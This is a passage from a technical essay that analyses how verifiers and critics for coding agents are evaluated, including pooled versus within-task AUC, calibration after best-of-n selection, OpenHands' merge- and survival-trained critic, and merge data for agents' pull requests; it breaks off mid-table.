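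The context limit could explain much of this, because a coding agent's record is often longer than an older critic can read. Shum and colleagues tested their own critic with different limits. At 32,000 tokens it could score only 12.5 percent of records, and its picks succeeded 67.4 percent of the time. At 64,000 tokens it could score 88.3 percent of records, and its success rate rose to 70.6 percent. At 256,000 tokens it could score them all, and the rate rose to 74.4 percent. The agent appears to be Max, in which case the gain over a single attempt at 32,000 tokens was 0.4 points. A critic with SWE-Gym's limit would therefore be unlikely to improve much on a single attempt, even if its scores were accurate.

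The explanation fits DeepSWE less well. Its limit of 76,000 tokens should let it score roughly nine in ten of Max's records, yet its picks were 4.4 points worse than those of Shum and colleagues' critic at 64,000 tokens. DeepSWE must have poorly ranked the attempts within its limit, at least at the top of the ranking, despite an AUC of 0.74.

The amount of training data may also matter. The SWE-Gym critic learned from 2,636 records. Shum and colleagues found that critics trained on fewer than 5,000 can choose worse as the number of attempts grows, because a single wrong attempt with an unusually high score can be selected over the correct ones. Beyond 25,000 records, selection improved little, but calibration and the separation between successes and failures continued to improve.

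### What pooled AUC measures

The other possible explanation is how Shum and colleagues computed the AUC. They pooled all 16,000 attempts, so a critic can raise its AUC just by giving higher scores to attempts at easy tasks.

In the two-task example from the first section, the critic scored every attempt at the easy task 0.8 and every attempt at the hard one 0.2. With ten attempts at each task, eight of them correct on the easy one and two on the hard one, there are 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong attempt:

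| Correct attempt from | Wrong attempt from | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 8 × 8 = 64 | Correct attempt |
| Easy task | Easy task | 8 × 2 = 16 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 2 × 8 = 16 | Tie |
| Hard task | Easy task | 2 × 2 = 4 | Wrong attempt |

The pooled AUC is (64 + 16)/100 = 0.80, counting each tie as half. This critic is also perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't improve best-of-n selection. It doesn't improve group-normalised training either, because every attempt in a group receives the same reward.

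In this example, 32 of the 100 pairs compare attempts at the same task, but with 500 tasks the share is tiny. Flash's 16,000 attempts contain about 8,260 correct and 7,740 wrong ones, which form about 64 million pairs. A task with 32 attempts contributes at most 16 × 16 = 256 same-task pairs, so 500 tasks contribute at most 128,000. At least 99.8 percent of the comparisons behind the pooled AUC are therefore between attempts at different tasks. Such comparisons are not used in best-of-n or group-normalised training.

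A critic could match every AUC in the table just by estimating how hard each task is. Suppose the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time on a third of the tasks, 50 percent on another third and 15 percent on the rest. Its average would be 52 percent, about the same as Flash's. A critic that scored every attempt by its task's success rate would have a pooled AUC of 0.83, higher than SWE-RM's.

This does not prove that the SWE-Gym critic works that way. A critic that can recognise a good patch will also tend to score it above bad patches for other tasks, so within-task skill raises the pooled AUC too. On the software issues mentioned earlier, the pooled and within-task AUCs differed by only 0.04. The pooled AUC can't distinguish the two cases. Computing the AUC separately for each task from the same scores, then averaging, would distinguish them, with tasks left out if all attempts succeed or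 all fail.

The two explanations may also be connected. Shum and colleagues note that hard tasks often produce very long records. If a critic gives a low default score to any record that is too long for it to read, it will mostly mark down attempts at hard tasks. This raises its pooled AUC without helping it choose between attempts at the same task.

### Training with SWE-RM as the reward

For the main training experiment, Shum and colleagues combined SWE-RM with the tests. An attempt that passes the tests earns 1 plus SWE-RM's score, a failed attempt earns the score alone, and an unfinished one earns the score minus 0.5. Since the score lies between 0 and 1, a failed attempt can't earn more than a passing one, and the score only ranks attempts with the same test result. This ranking is useful when all 16 attempts at a task fail, because the tests alone would give them equal rewards and the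 agent would learn nothing from it. But any patch the tests wrongly accept still earns more than one they wrongly reject.

After training with this hybrid reward, the agent solved 54.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8 percent after training on tests alone. The difference is 15 tasks, with one attempt at each, so it could partly be luck. But the hybrid reward was also ahead on four other benchmarks:

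| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated critic | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests. It produced faster progress at first but weaker progress later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in its scores.

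The critic in the last row is a third model. It was trained on only 5,000 records, and agents trained with it solved about half to two-thirds as many tasks as those trained with tests. Shum and colleagues describe it as poorly calibrated, but also as having a lower AUC than SWE-RM. B likewise had both poorer calibration and a lower AUC than A. The experiments therefore show that some critics with good selection gains work badly as rewards, but not whether poor calibration or poor ranking is the cause.

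### Poor ranking or poor calibration

There is reason to suspect the ranking, because group normalisation cancels some calibration errors completely. If a critic's scores are all half of what they should be, the group mean and standard deviation are also halved, and the normalised rewards stay the same. A calibration error therefore affects training on scores alone only if it changes the relative spacing of scores within a group. The hybrid reward is different because the size of the score matters relative to the fixed bonus of 1 for passing the tests.

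Some of the calibration error in these critics probably comes from the mix of successes and failures in their training data. When Shum and colleagues changed the ratio of successes to failures from 2:1 to 1:8, the ECE on Max's attempts rose from 0.121 to 0.541. The AUC fell only from 0.755 to 0.738, and the success rate of the picks from 71.0 to 70.6 percent. A critic trained on eight failures for every success underestimates Max, which succeeds two times in three, but still ranks Max's attempts in much the same order. B's training data had a ratio of 1:4, so part of its high ECE may be of this fairly harmless type.

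Shum and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for calibration. In policy-gradient training, the expected update is the average over attempts of the reward times the direction that makes the attempt more likely. They incorrectly claim that using a calibrated score as the reward gives the same expected update as using the true label. The critic in the two-task example is perfectly calibrated, but it gives all attempts at the same task the same score, so the expected update is zero, whereas the true labels would favour the correct attempts. Calibration ensures that errors average out among attempts with the same score, but not among attempts that use the same approach to a task.

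Their argument about AUC has a similar gap. They equate 1 − AUC with the share of pairs that push training in the wrong direction, but with group-normalised rewards this can hold only if the AUC is computed within each task.

Two simple tests could separate the causes. The first would recalibrate B by replacing each score with the success rate observed near it, keeping the scores in the same order, and then repeat the training. If training still collapsed, poor calibration would not be the main cause. The second would distort A's scores without changing their order. Shum and colleagues report neither test. Each would need several runs, because the outcome of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model and the algorithm. Venkatkrishna and colleagues point out that some models improve even with random rewards.

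### AUC claims for three other verifiers

Later verifiers come with AUCs that look comparable to SWE-RM's but measure different things.

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) have an agent explore the project and write a checklist for the issue, with each item weighted from 1 to 3. A language model then marks each item as met or not met, and the score is the weighted share of items met. They report an AUC of 0.886 for these scores on attempts by Qwen3-32B, with test results as the gold label. The paper gives a single figure for attempts at many tasks and doesn't mention averaging by task, so the AUC is most likely pooled across tasks.

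Pooling scores across tasks could also make this method's AUC too low, because its checklists differ in strictness. Suppose a strict checklist gives a correct patch 0.60 and a wrong one 0.40, while a lenient checklist for another task gives 0.95 and 0.80. The AUC within each task is 1, but the pooled AUC is 0.75, because the correct patch at 0.60 scores below the wrong one at 0.80.

The selection results are better evidence than the AUC. With 16 attempts per task, a random pick succeeded 22.6 percent of the time, the checklist's pick 40.6 percent, and a perfect pick 51.4 percent. The checklist therefore achieved about 62 percent of the possible gain, which it could not have done without some ability to tell better attempts from worse ones at the same task. Some of its disagreements with the tests may also be correct. On patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 judged 54 percent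 of the checklist's objections to be substantive, such as a missed root cause, though this is one model's assessment of another's output.

*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi et al., 2026) reports an AUC of 0.810 on SWE-bench Verified. Its verifier generates two to four questions about a patch, sends agents to search the code for answers, and then gives a verdict without running anything. According to the paper's appendix, the test set has 500 attempts by several models, half of them correct. The set is balanced overall but not within each task, so this AUC is pooled too. Differences between the models may also raise it, since a verifier can score a stronger model's patches higher based on their style, without checking them.

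Their verifier is also given the reference patch, which SWE-RM is not. It can therefore be used for training on issues that developers have already fixed, but not for choosing among patches for an unsolved issue. Even without asking any questions, the verifier had an AUC of 0.783. On the same test set, the SWE-Gym critic scored 0.610 and DeepSWE 0.667. In Shum and colleagues' table, they scored 0.776 and 0.758 on Flash's attempts. So one critic's AUC can differ by more than 0.16 between test sets, far more than the gaps between critics in that table.

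Training gives indirect evidence that the verifier can rank attempts at the same task, because Zeng and colleagues normalise rewards within groups of eight attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, their agent rose from 60.6 to 62.0 percent with the verifier's reward and to 62.4 percent with tests, but stayed at 60.6 percent with DeepSWE's reward. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it rose from 47.7 to 50.0 percent with the verifier's reward and ended at 47.3 percent with DeepSWE's. The verifier's reward brought no improvement on SWE-bench Pro.

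The same researchers also used their verifier to compare attempts at different tasks, and pooled AUC is a suitable measure for that use. Before reinforcement learning, they ranked 16,000 attempts at many tasks in a single list and trained the agent on the top 4,000. That agent solved 60.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2 percent for one trained on 4,000 attempts picked at random. However, such a ranking can fill the training set with attempts at easy tasks.

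*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often its verifier scores a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task. This within-task measure is equivalent to AUC except in how it weights tasks. The best result on Terminal-Bench was 78.3 percent. SWE-RM's pooled AUC happens to be the same, at 0.783, but only the within-task figure is directly relevant to selection.

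The method needs no training. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads two attempts and grades each on a 20-step scale. The researchers average all the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, instead of keeping only the most likely one. This avoids ties, which occurred in 26.7 percent of comparisons when the judge gave a single grade. In one database task, keeping the most likely grade on a five-point scale produced 88 ties in 100 runs and preferred the correct attempt in the other 12. Averaging over the same five grades preferred the correct attempt 69 times and the wrong one 31 times, and the 20-step scale improved this to 77 and 23.

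The gains in selection were modest. On SWE-bench Verified, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports that using the verifier to choose among three attempts, each by a different model, raised the success rate from an average of 76.1 percent to 78.2 percent. Perfect selection would have given 84.4 percent. Always submitting the attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 would have given 76.8 percent, 1.4 points less than the verifier's choices.

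| Verifier | Reported figure | Attempts compared | Success rate with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM | AUC 0.783 | Pooled over 500 tasks | 51.6% to 62.0%, best of 32 |
| Agentic Rubrics | AUC 0.886 | Probably pooled | 22.6% to 40.6%, best of 16 |
| Dockerless | AUC 0.810 | Pooled, several models | Needs the reference patch |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | Pairwise accuracy 78.3% | Same task | 83.1% to 86.5%, best of 5 |

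(The SWE-RM row is for Flash, and the last row is for Terminal-Bench, where a perfect pick would have reached 92.1 percent.)

### Calibration of the selected answers

SWE-RM's ECE of 0.051 on Flash is an average over all attempts. A system using best-of-32 submits only one attempt in 32, and a critic that is well calibrated on average can still be badly calibrated on the attempts it selects.

Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with 80 percent of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 20 percent correct. A critic scores every attempt either 0.74 or 0.26. It gives 0.74 to 90 percent of attempts at easy tasks and 10 percent of attempts at hard tasks, regardless of whether the attempt is correct. Overall, 74 percent of the attempts scored 0.74 are correct, as are 26 percent of those scored 0.26, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

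Best-of-32 finds an attempt with the higher score on nearly every easy task and 97 percent of hard ones. The submitted attempts therefore have an average score of 0.73, but only half of them are correct. A team that quoted the average score as its expected success rate would overstate that rate by 23 percentage points. A high score mostly indicated an easy task before selection, but almost every task has a high score afterward, so the score no longer indicates difficulty.

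Rare errors at the top of the scale have a similar effect. Suppose 1 percent of attempts score 0.99 but are right only half the time, and all the others have lower, perfectly calibrated scores. The ECE across all attempts is 0.005. With 32 attempts per task, 27 percent of tasks have at least one overrated attempt, and in those tasks an overrated attempt is submitted because it has the highest score. The ECE among submitted attempts is about 0.13.

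A verifier remains calibrated on the attempts it selects if it is calibrated at every score within each task and the attempts are independent. In that case, the scores of the losing attempts provide no further information about whether the winner is correct. Few teams can check this directly, because it takes many labelled attempts per task.

A much easier check is to run the selection, keep the one submitted attempt per task, and compare the average score of these attempts with their success rate. With 500 tasks, the success rate has a standard error of about 2 points, which is small enough to detect a gap like the one above. Sorting the submitted attempts into ten bins leaves about 50 in each, with a standard error of up to 7 points, so a small gap in a single bin could easily be noise. The check must use the same n as the deployed system, because the gap can change with n. In the two-score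 example, the average score overstates success by 8 points at n = 4 and by 23 at n = 32.

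## The OpenHands critic, trained on merges and surviving code

SWE-RM and the verifiers compared with it were checked against test results. Most everyday coding work has no such tests. A user asks for a change, the agent makes it, and the user keeps, edits or drops it. OpenHands, a company that develops an open-source coding agent of the same name, trained a critic on the outcomes of such work. The labels record whether maintainers merged the resulting pull request and how much of the agent's code was still in it when they did. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises the project, and a technical paper from the same group describes the experiments.

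### The 2025 critic and its test labels

The company's first critic was trained on unit test results. Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on attempts at SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks with tests. An attempt scored 1 if its patch passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. That score was the training target for the last action, and the target for each earlier action was 0.99 times the target for the next one. In a successful attempt of 100 actions, the target therefore rises from 0.37 at the first action to 1 at the last.

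Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent solved 60.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 66.4 percent when the system chose among five attempts. Not all of the 5.8-point gain came from the critic, because OpenHands also discarded patches that broke existing behaviour or failed a test reproducing the reported bug. Wang believed that, with enough data, a trained critic could generalise to software work beyond SWE-bench.

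### Segments, merges and survival

A conversation with a coding agent often contains several requests, so one label for the whole conversation would be too coarse. For the 2026 critic, the researchers split conversations into segments, each running from a user's request through the agent's actions to the point where the agent declares itself finished. Of the 151,837 segments, about 6 percent (roughly 9,000) had a merge label and about 4 percent (roughly 6,000) had a survival label.

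Every segment linked to a pull request receives that pull request's merge label. Suppose the agent fixes the calendar bug in one segment and writes a misleading help page in the next. If a maintainer rewrites the page and merges the rest, both segments count as successes.

Code survival gives each segment its own score. The researchers searched the agent's command output for commits (saved sets of changes) that it had created, ignored commits it had only mentioned, and matched them to the commits in the pull request. Where the evidence was ambiguous, they left the segment unlabelled. The score is

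survival = lines from the segment's commits that are in the final merged diff / all lines in those commits

Two lines match if they have the same file path, type of change and normalised text. If the agent changes 30 lines in one commit and 10 in another, and the merged diff contains 27 of the first and 5 of the second, survival is 32/40, or 0.8.

Code survival gives partial credit, but it compares text and doesn't measure what the code does. If a reviewer renames a variable on eight of the 40 lines, survival drops by 0.2 even though the program behaves the same. A bug that nobody notices before the merge doesn't lower survival at all. Both labels also exist only for work that reached a pull request. If a user gives up on a hopeless run before then, it has no outcome label, even though a critic should stop runs like it.

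Other measures track code survival for longer. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tracks the share of its agent's changes that remain in users' code after fixed intervals. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines after merge and found that agent-written lines were not modified sooner than human-written lines in the same repositories.

Such results can depend heavily on the method. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, varied nine measurement choices. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that code from Devin, an autonomous coding agent, was modified sooner than human code. Only 3 did when the standard errors allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. The OpenHands labels are also not independent, because segments from one pull request share its outcome, so an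 error margin that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

### Rubric features and what they predict

Few segments had outcome labels, so the researchers needed another source of supervision. They had a language model check every segment for 24 features, which they call Critic Rubrics. Thirteen describe the agent's conduct, such as misunderstanding the request or repeating a failed action at least three times. Nine describe the user's response, such as a correction or a request to undo the work, and two describe infrastructure faults.

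The critic has 4 billion parameters and learns to predict the features for every segment and, where a label exists, the outcome. It takes about one second per segment, whereas the reasoning model o3 takes 17 seconds to annotate one. During training and testing, its input was limited to 64,000 tokens, and longer records were cut off at the beginning. More than a tenth of production segments exceed that length, and the missing part may include the user's request. OpenHands has released a version that accepts up to 256,000 tokens and predicts 25 features plus success.

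On held-out production segments, the critic reproduced the annotations with an average AUC of 0.78. This measures agreement with the annotating model and doesn't show that the annotations are right. The researchers also compared success rates with and without each feature. The table gives the difference in percentage points, with an asterisk where it is statistically significant.

| Feature | Production | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym |
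|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | +1 | −21* | −21* |
| Insufficient testing | −1 | −21* | −14* |
| Misunderstood intention | −5* | −25* | −16* |
| Same failed action repeated | +6* | −20* | −19* |
| File-management errors | +6* | −2 | −3 |
| User asks to undo work | −13* | | |

On the benchmarks, agents that make obvious mistakes fail more often. In production, an incomplete implementation makes almost no difference to the outcome, and agents that repeat a failed action succeed more often. Either many of the annotations are wrong or the production outcome depends largely on something other than the quality of the work. For instance, longer and more ambitious sessions may contain more mistakes and also be more likely to end in a merge.

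The researchers combined the p-values from the three datasets by taking their harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest p-value and does not account for the direction of the effect. Repeating a failed action therefore has a combined p-value below 0.001, even though its association with success changes sign between production and the benchmarks.

### Training on benchmark runs alone

To test whether benchmark training transfers to production, the researchers trained a critic solely on 4,238 SWE-Gym attempts. It had an AUC of 0.48 on merges and 0.45 on survival, so it was no better than guessing. The best critics that also trained on production data reached 0.64 and 0.69. OpenHands concludes that critics trained on benchmarks transfer poorly to production.

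The critic also failed on another benchmark, SWE-bench. Its AUC there was 0.59, but when it chose among eight attempts, its picks succeeded 45.6 percent of the time, compared with 57.9 percent for random picks. A mismatch between tests and production outcomes can't explain this failure, because test results decide success in both SWE-Gym and SWE-bench.

The small training set might explain why the critic trained only on SWE-Gym attempts did not transfer, as with Shum and colleagues' critics trained on fewer than 5,000 records. OpenHands' other critics were trained on the same attempts plus a far larger set of production segments, so the experiment changes both the amount of data and its source. A comparison with equal amounts of data would be needed to show that test results are the poorer label.

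### Selection results against AUC

For the selection experiments, the agent attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified eight times, four with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four with Claude Opus 4.5. The best-of-8 figures cover only the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, because selection can't affect the rest. The researchers used three versions of the survival label. Two counted a segment as a success or failure, with success requiring either all its lines to survive or at least half. The third was the exact share of lines that survived, which the critic had to predict.

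| Training labels | AUC on own production label | AUC on SWE-bench | Best-of-8 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | 0.64 | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merges and rubrics | 0.58 | 0.64 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 0.62 | 63.6% |
| Survival (all lines) and rubrics | 0.69 | 0.62 | 73.8% |
| Survival (at least half) and rubrics | 0.54 | 0.66 | 72.1% |
| Survival (exact share) and rubrics | 0.51 | 0.62 | 45.6% |
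| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 or 0.45 | 0.59 | 45.6% |
| Random pick | 0.50 | 0.50 | 57.9% |

A developer could not have chosen the right critic for selection from either its production AUC or its SWE-bench AUC. The two critics trained on merges have the same SWE-bench AUC, but the one with the higher production AUC (0.64, against 0.58) selects no better than chance, while the other selects 15 points better. The three survival critics with a SWE-bench AUC of 0.62 range from 45.6 to 73.8 percent in selection.

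Pooling attempts from different tasks can cause such a mismatch. The best-of-2 results bound each critic's within-task AUC. By the earlier best-of-2 formula, the selection gain is the share of pairs with exactly one correct attempt times (within-task AUC − 0.5). With eight attempts per task, that share is at most 16 of 28 pairs, or 57 percent. The benchmark-trained critic did 8.6 points worse than chance when choosing between two attempts, so its within-task AUC was at most 0.35. The best survival critic did 8.9 points better than chance, so its within-task AUC was at least 0.66.

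The critic's headline best-of-8 gain of 15.9 points applies to only 148 tasks. Averaged over all 500, the gain is 4.7 points (15.9 × 148/500). That is close to the 4.6-point difference in another of the paper's tables, where the same critic reaches 77.8 percent and a random pick 73.2 percent, apparently over the full benchmark. Perfect selection would have reached about 86 percent, so the critic achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

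### Choosing between Sonnet and Opus

The researchers also tested selection separately for each language model. The next table shows the gains over a random pick, in percentage points, again on tasks with mixed outcomes.

| Training labels | Sonnet, best of 4 | Opus, best of 4 | Both, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Survival | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Survival (all lines) and rubrics | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
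| Survival (at least half) and rubrics | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Survival (exact share) and rubrics | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

The survival critic without rubrics improves results on Sonnet's attempts but worsens them on Opus's. The researchers attribute this reversal to overfitting and conclude that rubrics make critics robust to a change of model. The rubric critics do avoid a large loss on Opus, but their gains for either model alone are small. With at most 148 tasks, chance can easily move these figures by about three points.

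In the last column, the best rubric critic gains 15.9 points, and roughly 12 or 13 of them come from choosing between a Sonnet attempt and an Opus attempt. If the critic picked one finalist from each model's four attempts and a coin toss decided between the two, the gain would be the average of 3.9 and 2.6, or about 3 points. The critic trained on the exact share does slightly better than chance for each model separately but 12.3 points worse than chance for the two together, so it must often choose the weaker model's finalist.

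Some of this may be real judgement about particular patches, but a critic could also gain 12 points by giving higher scores to anything in the stronger model's style. Other figures in the paper allow a rough estimate of how much such a preference would add. A critic that accepts every attempt has a precision (the share of accepted attempts that are correct) equal to the success rate of the attempts it scores. On SWE-bench, several critics accept nearly every correct attempt and have a precision of 0.69. This could be the success rate for Sonnet alone, since it matches neither the 57.9 percent on the mixed tasks nor the 73.2 percent over all tasks.

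In that case, Opus succeeded about 77 percent of the time. The models' success rates differ only on the 148 mixed tasks, where a random Opus attempt would be right about 72 percent of the time and a random Sonnet attempt about 44 percent. The three best critics score between 72.1 and 73.8 percent, and the two worst score 45.6 percent. This reconstruction relies on rounded figures and a guess about the 0.69. If it is right, always submitting an Opus attempt would do about as well as using the rubric critics.

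A preference between models doesn't help a team that runs one agent several times. The relevant gains for that team are 3.9 and 2.6 points on tasks with mixed outcomes, and smaller over all tasks.

### Survival compared with merges as a label

OpenHands presents the AUCs of 0.69 for survival and 0.58 for merges as evidence that survival is the stronger training signal, even though fewer segments have a survival label. This is reasonable to expect because survival is attributed to a single segment, it records partial success, and the researchers suggest that it depends less on factors outside the agent's control, such as whether a reviewer is available.

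However, each AUC measures how well a critic predicts its own label. The survival critic predicted survival on 1,083 segments, and the merge critic predicted merges on 1,547. The survival critic's higher AUC may mean only that survival is easier to predict from the agent's record, not that it is a better measure of quality.

The gap between the survival and merge critics also depends on the training method. Without rubrics, the AUC is 0.65 for survival and 0.64 for merges, a difference well within sampling error. Adding rubrics raised the AUC for survival to 0.69 and lowered it for merges to 0.58. The 0.69 is the best result from three ways of using the survival label with rubrics. The other two gave 0.54 and 0.51, both below the merge critic's 0.58.

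Both kinds of critic can be compared on SWE-bench selection. With rubrics, the best survival critic picked correctly on 73.8 percent of the mixed tasks and the merge critic on 72.1 percent, a difference of two or three tasks. Without rubrics, the survival critic led by 6.5 points, or about ten tasks, but this could be because the two critics differed in their preference between Sonnet and Opus.

A fairer test would score both critics on both labels, using the same segments, and compare each with human judgments of the work. The paper uses no independent human rating of quality. It measures success by merges, surviving lines and unit tests, and a language model generates its rubric features. The paper explicitly treats survival as a learning signal, not as the truth about correctness.

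### Precision, recall and early stopping

The second way to use the critic is early stopping, a form of rejection sampling. The system goes through up to eight attempts in random order and submits the first that scores above 0.5. The best survival critic gained 17.7 points over a random pick on the mixed tasks, using an average of 1.35 attempts. The paper describes this as 83 percent less computation than always making eight attempts. A random pick needs only one attempt, though, so early stopping takes 35 percent more attempts than using no critic.

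For the same critic on SWE-bench, the paper reports a precision of 0.70 and a recall (another name for the true positive rate) of 0.98. These figures don't fit the early-stopping result well. If 70 percent of accepted attempts are correct, the first accepted attempt should be correct about 70 percent of the time, but early stopping succeeded about 76 percent of the time. Very uneven errors between tasks could explain the gap, but only barely.

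For other critics, the figures are inconsistent. The critic trained on the exact survival share has a recall of 1.00, so it should accept essentially every correct attempt and stop no later than the first one. Each of these tasks has at least one correct attempt among eight, so in a random order the first correct attempt comes, on average, no later than position 4.5. Yet this critic used an average of 4.80 attempts, and the benchmark-trained critic, with a recall of 0.99, used 5.12. The precision and recall must therefore come from a different threshold or a different set of attempts than the early-stopping results.

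One possibility is that the researchers chose the threshold for precision and recall to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of the two. When most attempts are correct, accepting all of them gives a high F1, as this comparison shows:

| Test data | Share of successes | F1 if everything is accepted | F1 of the critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, merges | 75% | 0.86 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| Production, survival | 54% | 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.71 |
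| SWE-bench | 69% | 0.82 | 0.81 to 0.82 |

(The shares are inferred from the precision of critics that accept nearly everything.)

On this measure, no critic is meaningfully better than one that accepts everything. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) reports a similar case. An untrained Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.75 for recognising successful coding attempts but identified only 51 of 14,704 failed ones. The trained verifier recognised 64 percent of the failures. The fault was obvious because the paper reports precision and recall separately for successes and failures.

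### Fine-tuning on selected segments

The researchers also used the critic to choose training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on 3,673 production segments chosen in three ways and tested each resulting agent on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training segments | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 233 | 46.6% |
| Random | 231 | 46.2% |
| Highest critic scores | 239 | 47.8% |
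| All lines survived | 252 | 50.4% |

The critic's choices gained 1.2 points, or six tasks, over the base model. Each success rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gain is too small to show that the critic helped. Segments chosen by their actual survival gained 3.8 points, which is more promising but comes from a single reported result.

The advantage of selecting by survival may also come simply from training on committed code. Every segment with a survival label contains committed code that could be traced to a pull request, while the random and critic-selected sets came from all production segments, including any in which the agent committed nothing. A better control would be a random sample of segments with survival labels. If that sample did as well as the segments in which all lines survived, the benefit would come from the committed code and not from the survival score.

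### The score as users see it

OpenHands now offers the critic in its products as an experimental feature and shows users its score as the likelihood of success, according to the documentation page *Critic*. An optional setting sends the agent back to improve its work when the score is below 0.6, by default up to three times. The command-line version also starts another round if the critic gives any single issue a probability above 75 percent, and it sends the agent the score and the issues found.

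The meaning of "success" here depends on the label. If the hosted critic was trained like the best one in the paper, its score estimates the chance that every line the agent committed reaches the merged version unchanged. A good patch counts as a failure if a reviewer corrects one code comment in it. Only about 54 percent of the labelled test segments were successes by this standard, so a well-calibrated critic's average score on them would be below the default threshold.

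The threshold for single issues has weaker support. The documentation gives insufficient testing as an example of an issue that sends the agent back to work, but in the production data, segments marked for this fault succeeded almost as often as the rest. More testing may well be worthwhile for other reasons.

Wang and Smith (2026) say in *The Verification Stack* that the critic predicts production outcomes with high accuracy. Their best survival critic has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.87 on production segments, which implies that about 62 percent of its verdicts are right. A critic that called every segment a success would be right about 54 percent of the time.

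## Merge decisions and diff size as labels for agents' pull requests

A merge label like those OpenHands used shows that somebody accepted a change, but people accept or ignore changes for many reasons besides quality. Several studies from 2026 measure how much those other reasons matter for agents' pull requests.

### From submission to decision

A contributor edits a copy of a project's code and opens a pull request, which shows the diff (the lines added, changed and deleted) with a written description. Automated checks run on the code. Reviewers may comment, approve or ask for changes, and the contributor may add commits. Somebody with the right to change the main code then merges the request or closes it unmerged. If nobody does either, it stays open.

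In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) looked up who had merged agents' fixes for slow or wasteful code. GitHub Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules open pull requests from bot accounts, so somebody else has to merge them. OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code use the account of the person running the agent, and that person also merged 81, 95 and 84 percent of the merged requests, respectively. Of 306 such self-merges, 209 came within an hour, nearly all without any written comments. The owner of the wavesurfer.js project merged one 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was supposed to save computed frequencies for reuse, but it never sets the field it later checks, so the program still recomputes them.

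Closures can be just as uninformative. Of the 480 rejected fixes, 61 percent had no stated reason, and Devin closed 37 itself under a rule about inactivity. In the crewAI project, the same diff appears in the data as both a failure and a success. Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated text in a prompt, nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the request after eight days. Four weeks later a human developer proposed the same deletion, another contributor approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it.

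Merge decisions also depend on reviewers' time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company under a "2x" mandate. Its pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, and the share of requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that across 224 organisations, people reviewed AI pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappears when contributors are weighted, so a few prolific users may account for it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that developers who own little of the code got their AI-assisted requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. AI code may also take longer to review when people do review it. *Who Pays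 the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8 percent more rounds than human code.

### The AIDev dataset

Most of the evidence comes from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents had opened in 116,211 GitHub repositories by August 2025. It also includes reviews, comments, commits and event histories for 33,596 of them, all from repositories with more than 100 stars. A later version adds the agent Jules and has 71,677 pull requests from such repositories.

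Codex opened 65 percent of the 33,596 pull requests, so pooled results mostly reflect Codex. The agents also do different work. Bug fixes make up about 40 percent of Copilot's requests and 20 percent of Codex's, according to the counts in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026). *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) links such differences to how people use each agent. For example, maintainers give Copilot an existing issue to resolve, while Devin can explore a project and choose tasks.

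AIDev identifies agents' pull requests by signs such as a bot account or a branch name, which do not establish who wrote each line. *Will It Survive?* includes an audit of 325 merged requests from the dataset. The agent made all the substantive changes in 67 percent of them, the agent and a person each made some in 22 percent, a person made them all in 6 percent, and the rest were unclear. A critic that reads the agent's record of work and is trained on merge decisions credits the agent with repairs that somebody else made.

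### Merge probabilities by agent

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, estimated how likely each agent's pull requests are to be merged. They collected closed requests up to November 2025 from the Python repositories in AIDev and fitted a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each repository. The last column gives the regression's prediction for an average repository. The raw rates come from the paper's counts for repositories with at least two requests from the agent.

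| Agent | Closed requests | Raw merge rate | Adjusted merge probability |
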